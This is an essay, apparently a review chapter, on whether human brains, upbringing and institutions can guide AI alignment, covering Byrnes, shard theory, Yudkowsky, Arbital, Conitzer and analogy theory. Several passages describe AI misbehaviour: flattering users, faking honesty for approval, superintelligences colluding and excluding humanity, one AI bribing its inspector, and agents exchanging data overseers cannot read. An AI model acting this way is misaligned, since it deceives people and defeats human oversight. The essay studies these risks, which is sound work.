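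More computation might make up for scarce data, which would weaken one argument for modelling AI on the brain. Sutton's argument relies on computing getting cheaper and gives no reason to expect an endless supply of new text, but the BabyLM rules limit the number of words and not the computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* examines a design that passes text through the same layers of a network repeatedly, and so uses more computation on each word. If methods like this work well enough, machines could become efficient learners in the way Sutton would predict, without much resemblance to a brain.

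Critics of imitation also point out that aircraft do not flap their wings. People who tried to fly by flapping artificial wings generally failed, and the engineers who succeeded used propellers, which no bird has. On this view, a brain is one of many ways to produce intelligence and probably a poor one to copy in silicon. Smith partly agrees, because a computer performs an enormous number of operations in the roughly one millisecond a nerve cell takes to fire. He concludes that the best method for a computer is unlikely to be the one the brain uses.

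Aircraft design drew partly on birds. The Wright brothers watched how birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and their first aircraft had wings that twisted too. The same aerodynamics keeps a gull and a cargo plane in the air, though no bird can lift a ton. Engineers had to work out which features of birds were essential to flight and which, like feathers, they could leave out. They could do this because they could measure lift in a wind tunnel.

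In all the cases Sutton discusses in "The Bitter Lesson", researchers could measure ability with a clear score, such as games won or words correctly transcribed. Search needs a score like this to optimize, and there is none for caring about people. A machine that maximizes its users' approval, for example, may simply learn to flatter them. The bitter lesson is therefore good evidence about how to make machines capable but poor evidence about how to make them kind. Humans are still the only working example of kindness.

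### Byrnes's search for the social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, imagines that someone has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built a machine on the same principles. In this scenario, the machine is powerful and ruthless and lies whenever lying would help it, and its worried programmers ask Byrnes what to change. Today's language models are not machines of this kind, so his answer applies to them only indirectly.

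Byrnes would change the reward function. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it, and the reward function is the rule that sets the number. Byrnes thinks the brain has one too. On his account, a learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly random and learns everything a person knows. A steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that the genes specify, which make food rewarding when a person is hungry and make pain unpleasant. Some of these drives are social, and he wants to find out how those work and write counterparts in code.

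He starts with humans because, if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well. If people can't, humanity is in trouble whatever anyone builds. He recognizes that this argument depends mostly on the machines being human-like enough.

The scientific puzzle is how genes could make anyone glad that a friend is happy. The cortex forms its own concepts after birth, and nothing in it comes with a label reading "my friend is pleased". Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a solution with four parts:

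1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Together they switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person".
2. A learning system connects that signal with richer concepts, so that it also switches on when the other person is absent. Fear of spiders works similarly. A baby may react only to something that skitters, while an adult shivers at the word.
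3. The steering part controls attention, and so controls what gets connected with what. A spider interrupts a daydream about a singer, and as a result the fear attaches to spiders rather than to the singer.
4. When the "other person" signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person, and the steering part can treat it that way.

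These parts let the brain reward a person for a friend's pleasure, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. He suggests that the same circuit produces the wish to be liked, because it is most active at moments such as eye contact, when the friend is usually thinking about that person. He calls this special case Approval Reward. The circuit runs in reverse for enemies, so a person enjoys their suffering and finds it satisfying to provoke them.

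Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain and the first two parts, fairly confident about the other two, and expects his account of the particular drives to be oversimplified at best. He can only guess where the cells behind the "other person" signal are, but he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its outputs lead, and testing those places one at a time.

In his view, a machine with Sympathy Reward alone would be a disaster, because it would try to give people as much pleasure as possible and might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward supplies the missing motives. In humans, it develops into pride in being honest or helpful and respect for what others want, and people with these motives do not usually force happiness on others.

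To build the counterparts, Byrnes would have the machine watch many videos of people, then find and label the concepts of human emotions it had formed. He would also reward the machine for paying attention to people. Sympathy could develop from watching, but a desire for approval would require live conversation with people who react to what the machine does. Programmers could choose whose approval counted. This approach at least avoids relying on a kind upbringing to work on a machine that lacks the innate machinery to respond to it.

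Byrnes's account becomes awkward when he asks how a machine would come to take pride in honesty. People often adopt a value because someone they admire holds it. Byrnes distrusts this route for machines, since seeming honest earns approval just as well as being honest and is probably easier to learn. He prefers to start with a desire that has nothing to do with other people. Someone who hates being confused and loves understanding things may come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He admits that he is describing himself, and that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a roundabout scheme. He takes this partly as a warning that the scheme may be fragile and partly as a sign that the human example contains ideas engineers would otherwise miss.

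### Turner and Pope on how values form

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that alignment researchers had neglected their best evidence, which was humans. Much of the field reasoned about idealized agents that maximize some quantity. But billions of humans are general intelligences that already exist, and some of their values are about things outside themselves, such as their children or the welfare of animals. Some process must have produced these values, so the question of how they form certainly has an answer.

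The argument's next step is that evolution shaped human values indirectly, by supplying a learning process and some crude rewards from which values develop within each lifetime. Genes cannot describe a particular daughter, yet parents love their particular daughters. A human childhood is therefore a closer parallel to the training of an AI system than evolution is.

Turner and Pope call their account of the process shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, illustrates it with a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts come more readily in similar situations. After many repetitions the person has a friendship "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.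 A person's values are a collection of such influences, and they need not aim at reward itself. Most people, for example, would refuse to press a button that gave them endless bliss if it also killed someone they loved.

Turner and Pope disagree with Byrnes about where to intervene, although both sides study people. Byrnes thinks the choice of reward function matters most. If Turner and Pope are right that crude rewards can produce love for a particular child, then refining the rewards matters less than understanding how experience turns them into values.

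Pope later applied the theory to a standard example of unintended values. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because these once helped them survive, and people now eat ice cream. Pessimists conclude that a training process cannot control what a mind ends up wanting. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replies that the mechanism is ordinary. Someone eats ice cream, the sweetness triggers a reward, and the person wants more. Without the reward, the person would not develop the craving. He therefore advises AI developers to avoid rewarding bad actions. He grants that this is hard, since developers often use reward functions that are themselves learned, and nobody knows exactly what those functions reward. This concession is important because developers cannot follow the advice if they cannot tell which actions the system is rewarding.

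Pope argues that facts about brains apply to machines because the two already learn in similar ways. Both build most of their model of the world by predicting what comes next, and use a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct behaviour. Because the engineers were mostly not trying to copy the brain, he infers that few methods of learning work well and that evolution and engineering found the same one. He expects the models' training on human writing to increase the resemblance. To the extent that this argument holds for motives, it gives less reason to copy the brain to improve ability, since engineers who arrive at the brain's methods anyway hardly need to consult it.

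The theory is open to doubt even as an account of people. *Shard Theory*, an essay that compares it with research in psychology and neuroscience, finds that it fits conditioning, in which a creature learns to associate a situation with a reward, but neglects top-down influences. For example, somebody who reads a book about farming and gives up meat changes dozens of habits at once, without a series of small rewards leading up to it. The theory also assumes that most circuits in the brain start out close to random. Byrnes agrees, but he acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists believe genes specify far more.

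### The objection from cruelty

The obvious objection is that humans are a terrible model. They have tortured and enslaved one another throughout history, and a superintelligence with Pizarro's motives would be no better than one with no human motives.

Byrnes replies that engineers need not copy every human trait. He would leave out the two drives that concern enemies, along with bloodlust and teenage angst. Engineers, unlike parents, could remove spite by leaving it out of the reward function. This answers only part of the objection, because much cruelty involves no spite. Guards and clerks have taken part in atrocities because the people around them approved, and approval is one of the drives Byrnes wants to keep. Other cruelty comes from indifference. He notes that people constantly and unconsciously decide whether to feel for someone or shut them out, and that they lean towards whichever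 feels better. A machine that drew the boundary of its sympathy in the wrong place might treat people as people treat bacteria, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Defenders of the approach also find some encouragement in how much people vary in kindness, because researchers can learn from the differences. Some people give a kidney to a stranger, and whatever sets them apart must come from how they were born or what they lived through. Picking the kindest person in a thousand is also a mild form of selection, equivalent to keeping the kinder half of a crowd ten times in a row. If so little selection makes a visible difference, deliberate design might achieve much more. Plans to keep AI safe through human supervisors already assume that some people deserve trust, and *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, an essay on LessWrong, urges researchers to find out what makes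 them trustworthy.

Variation among people cannot show how a kind person would behave with vastly more power than everyone else. Byrnes has gone back and forth on this question. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, whereas a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. But he also dislikes lying to people who would not mind, which suggests that he is honest out of pride as well as fear. Parents, too, often devote themselves to infants who could never punish them for neglect.

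Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew as evidence about rulers. Lee led Singapore for three decades and, Byrnes thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee detained opponents without trial, and some of them would disagree. He also had far less power over Singaporeans than a superintelligence might have over everyone. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive that kind of power imbalance, but that such motives do not arise automatically. His best guess at how to produce them is the indirect route from hating confusion to taking pride in honesty.

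## The case that human analogies fail

Anyone who models AI on human minds or institutions assumes that what works on people would also work on a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued against that assumption since at least 2008, a decade before language models could hold a conversation. He thinks intelligence can take forms very unlike the human one. He also thinks people underestimate how much their social arrangements depend on human nature, because they have never dealt with anyone who lacked it.

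### The space of possible minds

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) writes that in 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman asked researchers to describe the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds.

Yudkowsky drew the best-known map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). All humans fit into one tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. Around the dot are minds smarter than people but still recognizable as persons. Far beyond those are possible AIs so odd that nobody would see anything of a person in them. Two AI designs, he writes, might be "less similar to each other than you are to a petunia". A person and a petunia at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed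 in two billion years.

Yudkowsky supports this with arithmetic. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. He therefore distrusts anyone who says that all minds do something, or that none do. He suspects they have imagined themselves in the machine's place and reported what they would do.

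Yudkowsky would answer the charge of arrogance from followers of Burke and Hayek by calling it parochial to treat one species' customs as laws of intelligence. *Mind design space is wide*, a page on Arbital, the explanatory website where he published much of his work on alignment, describes the mistake as picturing AIs as a strange tribe across the river and asking about its customs. Such a tribe would still have parents, fear of death and a sense of shame, which an AI might not have.

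However, which minds engineers will build can't be inferred from the size of the space. Almost every possible arrangement of letters is gibberish, yet nearly every page in a library is readable, because writers don't choose letters at random. AI companies don't choose minds at random either. They train their systems largely on human writing, and Pope expects brains and machines to have arrived at similar methods of learning. The map refutes the inference that a machine must have some trait because every intelligent being so far has had it, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular machine will be alien. Arbital even draws the hopeful conclusion that if most possible minds have some unwelcome property, designers may still be able to find an unusual one that lacks it.

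### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) takes its name from the plot of an old television show, which he had heard about second-hand. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and fits it to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. The plot is absurd because a lever does nothing without the machinery it controls.

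Yudkowsky thinks people who propose to raise an AI in a loving home make the captain's mistake, with the upbringing as the lever. Upbringing varies from family to family, so people notice it and credit it for how children turn out. Hardly anyone thinks about the machinery in a child's brain that makes the child respond to kindness, because practically every child has it. He invites doubters to try "raising a fish as a Mormon", since fish don't have that machinery.

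The argument's most important step is a comparison with biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and grow fur in response. Similarly, a mind that becomes kind only if its parents treat it kindly is more complicated than one that is kind regardless. Anyone who could build the first could therefore build the second, and wouldn't need the upbringing. A machine that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible would still want only that, however lovingly it was raised.

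He also offers some evidence that children don't simply absorb what surrounds them. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of languages turn it into a creole, a new language with its own grammar. His other example, that Soviet propaganda failed to produce selfless workers, is weaker because Soviet citizens had many reasons besides human nature to ignore it.

The proposal to raise AI well still has supporters. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, recommends that alignment researchers study caregivers such as parents, grandparents and preschool teachers. The lever argument counts against any version of this proposal that relies on the machine to respond as a child would. It counts much less against Byrnes, who accepts the argument and wants to build the machinery. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, he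 warns that an innate drive behind altruism is a brain circuit that may correspond only loosely to the English word. An engineer who gave a machine the dictionary definition of altruism would therefore have installed a different lever from the human one.

### What training on human writing changes

*Detached Lever Fallacy* is about AI that people program by hand. In 2008, programmers were obviously not going to write code that made a machine resent low status and plot against its makers, so Yudkowsky concluded that a machine would lack such responses unless somebody put them in.

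Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well, and this can produce machinery that no programmer designed, much as natural selection did. The text is full of people returning kindness for kindness and insult for insult, so a model has to learn those patterns to predict what comes next. The argument from hand-written code therefore no longer shows that a model will lack these responses. It is still uncertain whether the model has acquired the responses themselves or only learned to portray them.

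*Nature less than nurture for AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that training data matters more to an AI than anything its builders put in at the start. One reader objected that a rock raised in a loving family would still just sit there. A more serious objection was that an environment becomes training data only once someone specifies how events turn into rewards or penalties. A child's brain does this itself, but for a model, engineers have to decide what reward or penalty an event such as a hug produces.

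Yudkowsky has since restated his position for trained models with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say and gets very good at it while staying sober. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve them would make her sober again. They argue that a model is in a similar position, because predicting thousands of different people is a different job from being one of them. People often predict one another by briefly feeling what the other person feels, which works because their brains are alike, but a model can't use this shortcut.

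The actress analogy is a good argument against the view that human text must produce a human mind, but it is less convincing as evidence that human text produces an alien one. Drunkenness makes people worse at predicting and kindness doesn't, so there is no obvious reason training would remove kindness if it forms. The actress also had a personality before she walked into the bar, whereas a model has none before training. Whatever the model is like inside must therefore come from its design and training, and most of that training is on human text.

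Companies also train their models to play one fairly consistent character. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this only to make the models better at acting the part. They say a model trained entirely on humanity's kind words might move them to tears, but add, "It wouldn't be real." *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, also from the supplement, cites ChatGPT's apparent enthusiasm for leading mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis as a sign that trained models end up with different values from people. But flatterers and cult leaders do this too, and the behaviour could equally come from rewarding a model for pleasing its users.

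Yudkowsky had made a related point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He wrote that words record only the surface of human thought and that nobody can put the rest into a dataset. A model that predicts the words well must have some internal process that produces them, but it need not be the one people have. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the evidence behind the book. Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Neither side can settle much about what produces a model's words by arguing, because the answer depends on how particular systems work inside.

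### Airliners, Go and Kasparov against the World

A firm or a government might seem a better model than a child. The Harvard Gazette reports that Weyl, who counts both as existing superintelligences, also compared superintelligence to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* examines, one ability at a time, whether corporations count as superintelligences.

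It first distinguishes tasks that people can divide up from tasks they can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Go can't be divided up this way. Suppose a company the size of Microsoft had needed to beat the world champion at Go in 2010, when programs were still weaker than the best professionals. It could have chosen its strongest player and perhaps given that person some advisers, but it would probably have lost.

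Adding people does little to improve a group's best idea. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten independent ideas will average about 123, the best of a hundred about 138 and the best of a thousand about 149, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. These figures are optimistic, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognize the best one. When the program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, a professional commentator took it for a mistake, and a committee of experts would probably have voted it down.

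Arbital's other example is a real chess game. On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, began playing White over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Each side had about a day per move. The World Team chose its moves by vote, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Microsoft, the sponsor, appointed four young players to recommend moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

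Arbital mentions only that Kasparov won. *Kasparov versus the World*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen, uses the same game as evidence of what large groups can do. Kasparov said he had put more effort into it than into any other game of his career, and that he often couldn't tell who was ahead for most of the game. He was also reading the World Team's public discussions. Another world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996.

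Nielsen attributes the difference to how the World Team organized itself. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, was 15 and had just become US women's champion. She read the public forum, corresponded with stronger players and kept a shared record of every line of play and its refutation, so nobody wasted time on moves others had already ruled out. On move 10 she proposed a queen move not found in any earlier recorded game, and the voters followed her recommendations for the next 40 moves.

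Sources disagree about how the World lost. *Reinventing Discovery*, a Physics Today review of Nielsen's later book, attributes the loss to move 51, which it says the team chose after someone had compromised the voting system. Microsoft said cheating had made a difference only on move 59. Later computer analysis found that the World could have drawn until move 54, when the voters followed Krush into a losing line and rejected another adviser's better suggestion.

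Readers of Nielsen's essay disputed how much of the credit belonged to the crowd. One of them, a strong player, thought Krush and a few grandmasters had really played the game while everyone else voted for their recommendations. He put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, a gap at which the weaker player normally scores about one point in eight. He also pointed out that a slow game helps the weaker side. At a move a day, he had trouble with opponents he could otherwise beat blindfolded. If he is right, much of the World's strength came from extra time rather than extra people, and a very fast machine would have plenty of time to think.

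The game supports Arbital's conclusion, though less simply than Arbital suggests. With good organization, a crowd that would have lost easily came within a few moves of drawing with the best player alive, so structure can help a great deal even with a task that people can't divide. A reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* made a similar suggestion about firms, whose structures have evolved over time. But 50,000 people with a forum, expert advice and computers still didn't outplay the best human. An ordinary chess program on a phone now plays far better than Kasparov ever did.

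Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to you, if it never makes a mistake that you could have predicted. A chess program is efficient relative to most people, so when it makes a move that looks foolish, they should assume they have missed something. Nobody assumes the same about a company's decisions, and share prices often jump when a firm dismisses a chief executive whose errors outsiders had complained about for years. Short-term prices in a busy market are close to efficient in this sense, but no known institution comes close in its strategy.

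A reader replied that few arguments about AI risk depend on a machine being better than people at everything, and that an idealized corporation is a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealized human. The reader added that a good way to align organizations would be worth considering for AI, and vice versa. Yudkowsky answered that efficiency helps distinguish superintelligence from much weaker things that people are tempted to worry about just as much.

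### Speed, copies and staff who can refuse

*Corporations vs. superintelligences* then compares firms with a paperclip maximizer, the standard imaginary example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal. A corporation is no faster than the people in it. A board that needs a week to decide won't need less time because the firm has hired ten thousand people. This slowness is one reason governments can usually keep up with companies, even though governments are slow too. A fast machine could act before people had begun to organize a response.

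A company that wants another engineer like its best one has to find, hire and train someone. A superintelligence could run another copy of itself as soon as it had the hardware. Arbital assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly, which is plausible if they share a goal about the outside world, such as making more paperclips. It is less obvious if each copy cares about its own survival or if the copies have spent months on different work.

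Firms also can't do much to redesign their employees' brains. They can train people and reorganize departments, but Arbital says that attempts at deeper change tend to end in bureaucracy. It also argues that companies have little interest in improving how they think, citing how few use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. That is weak evidence, since a firm may have other reasons to avoid these markets, and the Kaizen factories that Weyl admires did get better at improving. But the general point holds, because even those factories couldn't redesign their workers' brains.

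The last difference is that a corporation acts through employees with their own interests, which the law can use to deter crime. If a chief executive had a rival murdered, the shareholders would get most of the benefit while the executive went to prison. Employees can also refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist. Arbital concedes that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but even their employees would object to being killed for the company's goals.

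Anyone planning something terrible has to worry that their staff might refuse to help, even though staff refuse less often than one would hope, as the guards and clerks who helped carry out atrocities show. A machine that did all its own work would not face this risk.

Arbital objects to two conclusions people draw from comparing superintelligence to corporations. One is that superintelligence must be manageable because corporations are. The other is that corporations are the real danger, which doesn't follow unless superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

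The contrast applies to firms made of people, but companies are changing. A company that replaces its staff with AI agents becomes faster, can copy its best workers and loses the employees who might have refused orders. It could keep its name, board and legal duties, so a regulator used to supervising firms run by people might be slow to notice how much had changed.

### Institutions as workarounds

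One item on Arbital's list suggests a more general argument. When a problem is too big for one person, people have to divide it and coordinate by talking, which conveys limited information. A superintelligence might use a bigger brain instead. If so, much of what looks like the accumulated wisdom of organizations is a set of workarounds for human limits, which a machine without those limits would not need.

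People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a manager can't follow everything that a thousand employees know. Companies therefore rely on weekly reports, summaries of those reports and layers of managers to read them. Societies also need medical schools and textbooks, because a surgeon trains for more than a decade and most of that skill is lost when the surgeon dies. A trained AI model can be copied much like any other large file. A designer who organized such models into departments that sent one another memos might reproduce the same communication bottleneck that human organizations have.

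On this view, the third premise of the arrogance argument, that nobody fully knows why the rules work, understates what people know. For example, people know why firms hold meetings. When a practice exists because of a human limit, a designer can check whether the machine shares that limit. If it doesn't, the designer has no reason to copy the practice just because it is old.

But some workarounds for human limits have side effects that people rely on. A dictator's death gives a country a chance to start again, without any constitution having to provide for it. Conspirators have to talk to one another, which is how many of them get caught. Slow communication in plain language also leaves a record that outsiders can read later. If AI agents exchanged raw internal data, they might work faster, but their supervisors couldn't read the exchanges. Removing a workaround because machines don't need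 it may therefore take away a side effect that people still need.

Many institutions were not workarounds in this sense. Banks separate trading from settlement because a trader may profit from hiding a loss, and a clever machine with its own aims could have the same motive. Prices might also be useful among machines if they had different owners and information. But separating the two jobs at a bank would be less of a safeguard if copies of the same model did both, because fraud would no longer require two different parties to conspire.

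### Conitzer's ants

Yudkowsky's arguments are about the machine, while Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is more concerned with the people giving it instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he assumes that alignment works, meaning that a superintelligence does what its makers specified, and asks whether they would have specified anything sensible. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he makes ants the designers and humans the superintelligence, and tells the story through imaginary memoirs.

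In the first, ants have made humans who want what ants want. The humans build bridges for the colony and throw spears at anteaters, and find both deeply satisfying. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans have no idea what to do. They have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to.

The ants do worse when they allow the humans more initiative. In the second memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms that cover much of the land. They release each anteater right beside a colony and spear it, usually in time. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards, whereas stories about badly specified goals tend to have endings that a careful designer could have foreseen.

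Several memoirs then describe humans under restrictions that resemble real AI safety proposals. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain a fungus to them. Humans who may only do things that ants would recognize can steer an infected ant away from the colony, but may not develop an antifungal drug. In both cases, many ants die of something that humans could have prevented.

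When humans face fewer restrictions and may do anything except alter an ant hill, they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up consulting the ants and tries to work out what they would want if they understood physics. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed.

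Courts, markets and good parents are the best arrangements people know, but designers who propose them for a superintelligence may be like ants who ask for a bridge because they can't think of anything better. Hayek's remedy for a designer's ignorance, which is to rely on inherited rules, doesn't help here, because an ant that followed its colony's inherited rules would still never ask for an antifungal drug.

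Conitzer admits that the analogy fails in several ways; for example, ants didn't create people and couldn't have. The more important doubt is whether a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Nobody can teach an ant what a fungus is, but people can learn a great deal from someone who knows more, especially a patient teacher. If a superintelligence were only somewhat beyond the best human experts, people could still give useful input on its decisions. Conitzer accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to be confident of it, and says quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp. He also suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, and that their work may suit it well.

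The case against human analogies uses many analogies itself, which is a little awkward. Conitzer uses one about ants, and Yudkowsky and Soares use one about an actress. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's main evidence that training may fail to instil the goal it rewards comes from human history. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet they invented contraception. A partial defence is that one failure is enough to refute a claim that a method always works, so a human case can serve as a warning even if human institutions make poor templates. But it can't show that the method will always fail, and *AGI Ruin* often sounds almost certain that it will.

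### One AI or many

Several of Arbital's points concern a machine far more capable than everyone else. Critics say this assumes what needs to be proved. Corporations behave tolerably because other corporations, governments and customers constrain them, and a superintelligence might have equally powerful rivals. In a debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson imagined an unknown company suddenly coming to dominate most industries, and asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening.

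Arbital's answer is that a small lead could grow. Suppose one project is two months ahead of the next when its system begins to think much faster than people. At ten thousand times human speed, the figure in Bostrom's example of a fast mind, two months amount to almost 1,700 years of thought. But thinking is only part of the work. A system that needed better chips would have to wait for a factory to make them, and its faster thinking would not make the factory run ten thousand times faster.

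Yudkowsky's other reply applies even if no single AI leads. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and says the natural outcome is that the twenty cooperate and leave humanity out. They would establish trust through the kind of code inspection that *Gaming the Future* proposes, and people couldn't take part. He applies this to plans that use one AI to check another. Suppose a machine with the hidden goal of making staples designs a technology, and a machine with the hidden goal of making paperclips inspects it. The designer could commit to sharing the proceeds with any inspector that approved the design. The people who set up the check would see two seemingly independent systems agree that nothing was wrong.

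*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), written largely in response to *Gaming the Future*, takes seriously the worry that powerful AIs might deal with one another by voluntary agreement, with all the checks and balances the book recommends, and still act towards people like an unrestrained government. Human history has a parallel in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where rival European powers negotiated rules for claiming territory in Africa without any African state taking part. The balance of power among the Europeans did not protect the people living in Africa.

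Yudkowsky's reply depends on machines being able to read and trust one another, which he asserts more than he demonstrates. Companies have good reasons to hide their models' workings from competitors. A company can also inspect its own model far more closely than a rival's model can, which might make secret agreements between the two models risky.

Yudkowsky's scenario also starts with twenty superintelligences already in place. If AI improves gradually, there may be a long period in which AI systems depend on people for electricity, money and permission to operate, and so have reasons to bargain with them. Rules that people set during that period could shape what came afterwards, if AI systems still had some reason to follow them once they no longer needed people.

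## What must hold for a human analogy to be relevant

Törnberg holds that human institutions supply hypotheses for experiments to test, a view between the case for human models and the case against them. On this view, AI designers can learn from courts, firms and families, but only under certain conditions. Stating them requires care, because an analogy can look convincing for reasons unrelated to its conclusion. Philosophers of science have long studied this problem, mostly with examples from physics, medicine and mathematics.

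### How philosophers judge analogies

The obvious way to judge an analogy is to count similarities. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants too. John Stuart Mill later quantified this kind of reasoning. He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one.

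According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because nobody can say what counts as one property and because people who propose an analogy choose which similarities to mention. Some similarities even weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to support life then because the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold. Similarly, giving a group of AI agents departments, job titles and a chief executive makes it look more like a firm but may not make it easier to control.

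In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed to look at causes instead. She drew an analogy as a table with the source in one column and the target in the other. Reading across the table shows how the two resemble each other. Reading down a column shows how the features of one system depend on one another, for example whether the right to appeal is part of what makes a court's verdicts fair. Hesse required three things of a scientific analogy:

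1. The source and the target share features that people can observe, and not only the same mathematics.
2. In the source, the shared features have a causal link to the feature in the conclusion, and nothing rules out the same kind of link in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse thought they could then no longer accept the analogy, because it broke the last of these rules.

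The encyclopedia argues that all three rules are too strict. Mathematicians reason from rectangles to boxes without relying on anything observable. Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, although he knew of no causal link between that attraction and the properties he had compared. Nobody can tell which properties are essential without knowing the conclusion. The number of dimensions is a basic difference between rectangles and boxes, yet many conclusions about boxes can still be drawn from rectangles.

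The philosopher Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, defends a more flexible standard. Someone who proposes an analogy must state a clear connection within the source, such as a cause, a proof or a strong statistical pattern. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. For example, among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If two adjacent sides add up to a fixed length *c* and one of them is *x*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which is largest when *x* is half of *c*. This proof uses a formula for area, a fixed total and a rule for finding a maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so it is reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area, which is true.

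Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer responsible for the illness of a customer whose bottle of ginger beer had contained a dead snail, because the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court applied the rule to engineers whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane that had injured a workman, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane looks far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the judges considered whether the reason for the rule applied.

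Bartha's test does not count unchecked features against an analogy. The target must share at least one of the features that the connection depends on, and must not be known to lack any of them. This leniency is sensible for a mathematician choosing a conjecture to work on, who loses a few weeks if it turns out false, but it would be reckless for somebody deciding whether to let AI judges run a court.

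John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks whether an analogy is good depends entirely on particular facts about the things being compared. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the morning sun while the plains are still dark, so he concluded that the moon had mountains, and he estimated their height reasonably well. According to Norton, Galileo's inference was justified because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows the same way in both places, which Norton calls the "fact of analogy".

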